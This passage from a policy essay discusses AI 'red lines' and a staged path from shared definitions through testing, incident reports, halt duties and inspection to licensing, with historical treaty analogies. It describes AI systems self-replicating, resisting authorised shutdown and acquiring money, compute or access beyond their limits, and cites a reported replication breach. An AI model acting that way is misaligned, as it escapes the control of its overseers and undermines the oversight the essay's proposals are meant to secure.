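A workable red line could then forbid AI systems from obtaining money, computers or access beyond their authorised limits, or from resisting an authorised order to stop. This is narrower than the Beijing wording, but two inspectors reading the same logs would usually agree on whether a system had crossed it.

### From a red line to a licence

A red line by itself only names what is wrong. Governments could add duties in steps until they were restricting general agents themselves.

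| Step | What it adds | Sign that people are ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | Everyone counts the same event as a breach | Two governments classify the same incident differently |
| Mandatory testing | Evidence before release | Developers publish results for an older or weaker version |
| Incident reports | Evidence from real use | Outsiders keep revealing breaches before developers do |
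| Duty to halt | An immediate cost for crossing the line | Billing records show the model still in use after a breach |
| Inspection | Someone other than the developer checks the records | Logs go missing, or visits start late |
| Licence | Nobody may run a general agent without permission | Authorised teams can buy or rent unlicensed agents |

Some of these steps can happen at the same time. Many developers already test their models and report some incidents, so governments could require both while diplomats work on the definition. Testing before release is most important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

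Incident reports need an outside check, because a low count could mean either that systems are safe or that companies aren't reporting incidents. If journalists and security firms independently found 20 breaches and developers had already reported only five of them, the reporting rate would be about 25%. Several laws set deadlines for reports, but a deadline doesn't reveal the breaches that developers leave unreported.

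A duty to halt goes further than the Paris Call, in which developers promised to be able to shut models down but did not commit to doing so in any particular case. It could require developers to stop every copy they control after an unauthorised replication, until an independent evaluator finds the cause. Defensive services that run on the same model would stop too, so defenders would need a spare model from another developer.

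States that have signed nothing matter most when it comes to inspection. The leaders who signed the September call asked only to explore an institution that could enable inspection. Licensing, the last step, requires a regulator to say which systems need a licence, a question the red line avoided. But by then legislators would have records to work from. If 40 of 50 breaches involved systems that could run their own code and had no stopping point, that would be good evidence for including those two features in the definition.

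### Whether weak promises lead to strong ones

Critics can fairly object that a declaration without verification constrains only the countries that intend to comply. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme under a treaty that had no inspectors. The Paris Call is weaker than that treaty, and two of the countries that matter most have not signed it.

The history of poison gas supports both the critics and their opponents. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but let states keep their stocks. Italy had ratified it and still used mustard gas in Ethiopia a decade later. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned possession and provided for inspectors, opened for signature in 1993. A ban on behaviour did come before a ban on the weapons themselves, but the second ban took another 68 years. No one can show that the protocol caused the convention, since the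 end of the Cold War also helped.

Other promises became binding rules much faster. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not commit to cutting the chemicals that deplete it. Two and a half years later they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. By June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health had rules for every laboratory it funded. The biologists had no inspectors, but most of the laboratories depended on government money. Governments also buy a great deal of AI, and they could refuse any model whose developer had not tested it for replication. That would not affect a company that can do without government contracts. People also remember these two cases because they went well, so they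 may not be typical.

A second objection is that AI may cross the lines before they bind anyone. According to the Fudan researchers, it crossed the first one nine months after the Beijing meeting. Supporters of red lines can reply that a norm can survive an early breach. The Geneva Protocol itself was partly a reaction to the use of gas in the First World War. For replication, though, this reply holds only while people can still find and delete the copies. If an agent copied itself faster than people removed the copies, nobody would be in a position to negotiate.

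Supporters of stricter rules worry most about false reassurance. Most of the world's states eventually joined the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of policy, but many of them were at war by 1939. Governments that had banned replication might similarly feel they had dealt with rogue agents, while the number of people able to build one kept growing. Ministers may also be less willing to support inspections once they have signed an agreement.

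Negotiators could reduce this danger by including the later steps, with dates, in the first agreement. For example, the agreement could make testing compulsory after one year and require the parties to admit inspectors after two. Any party that wanted a delay would have to request it publicly. The next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, would be a natural place to ask each government which of these steps it has taken.
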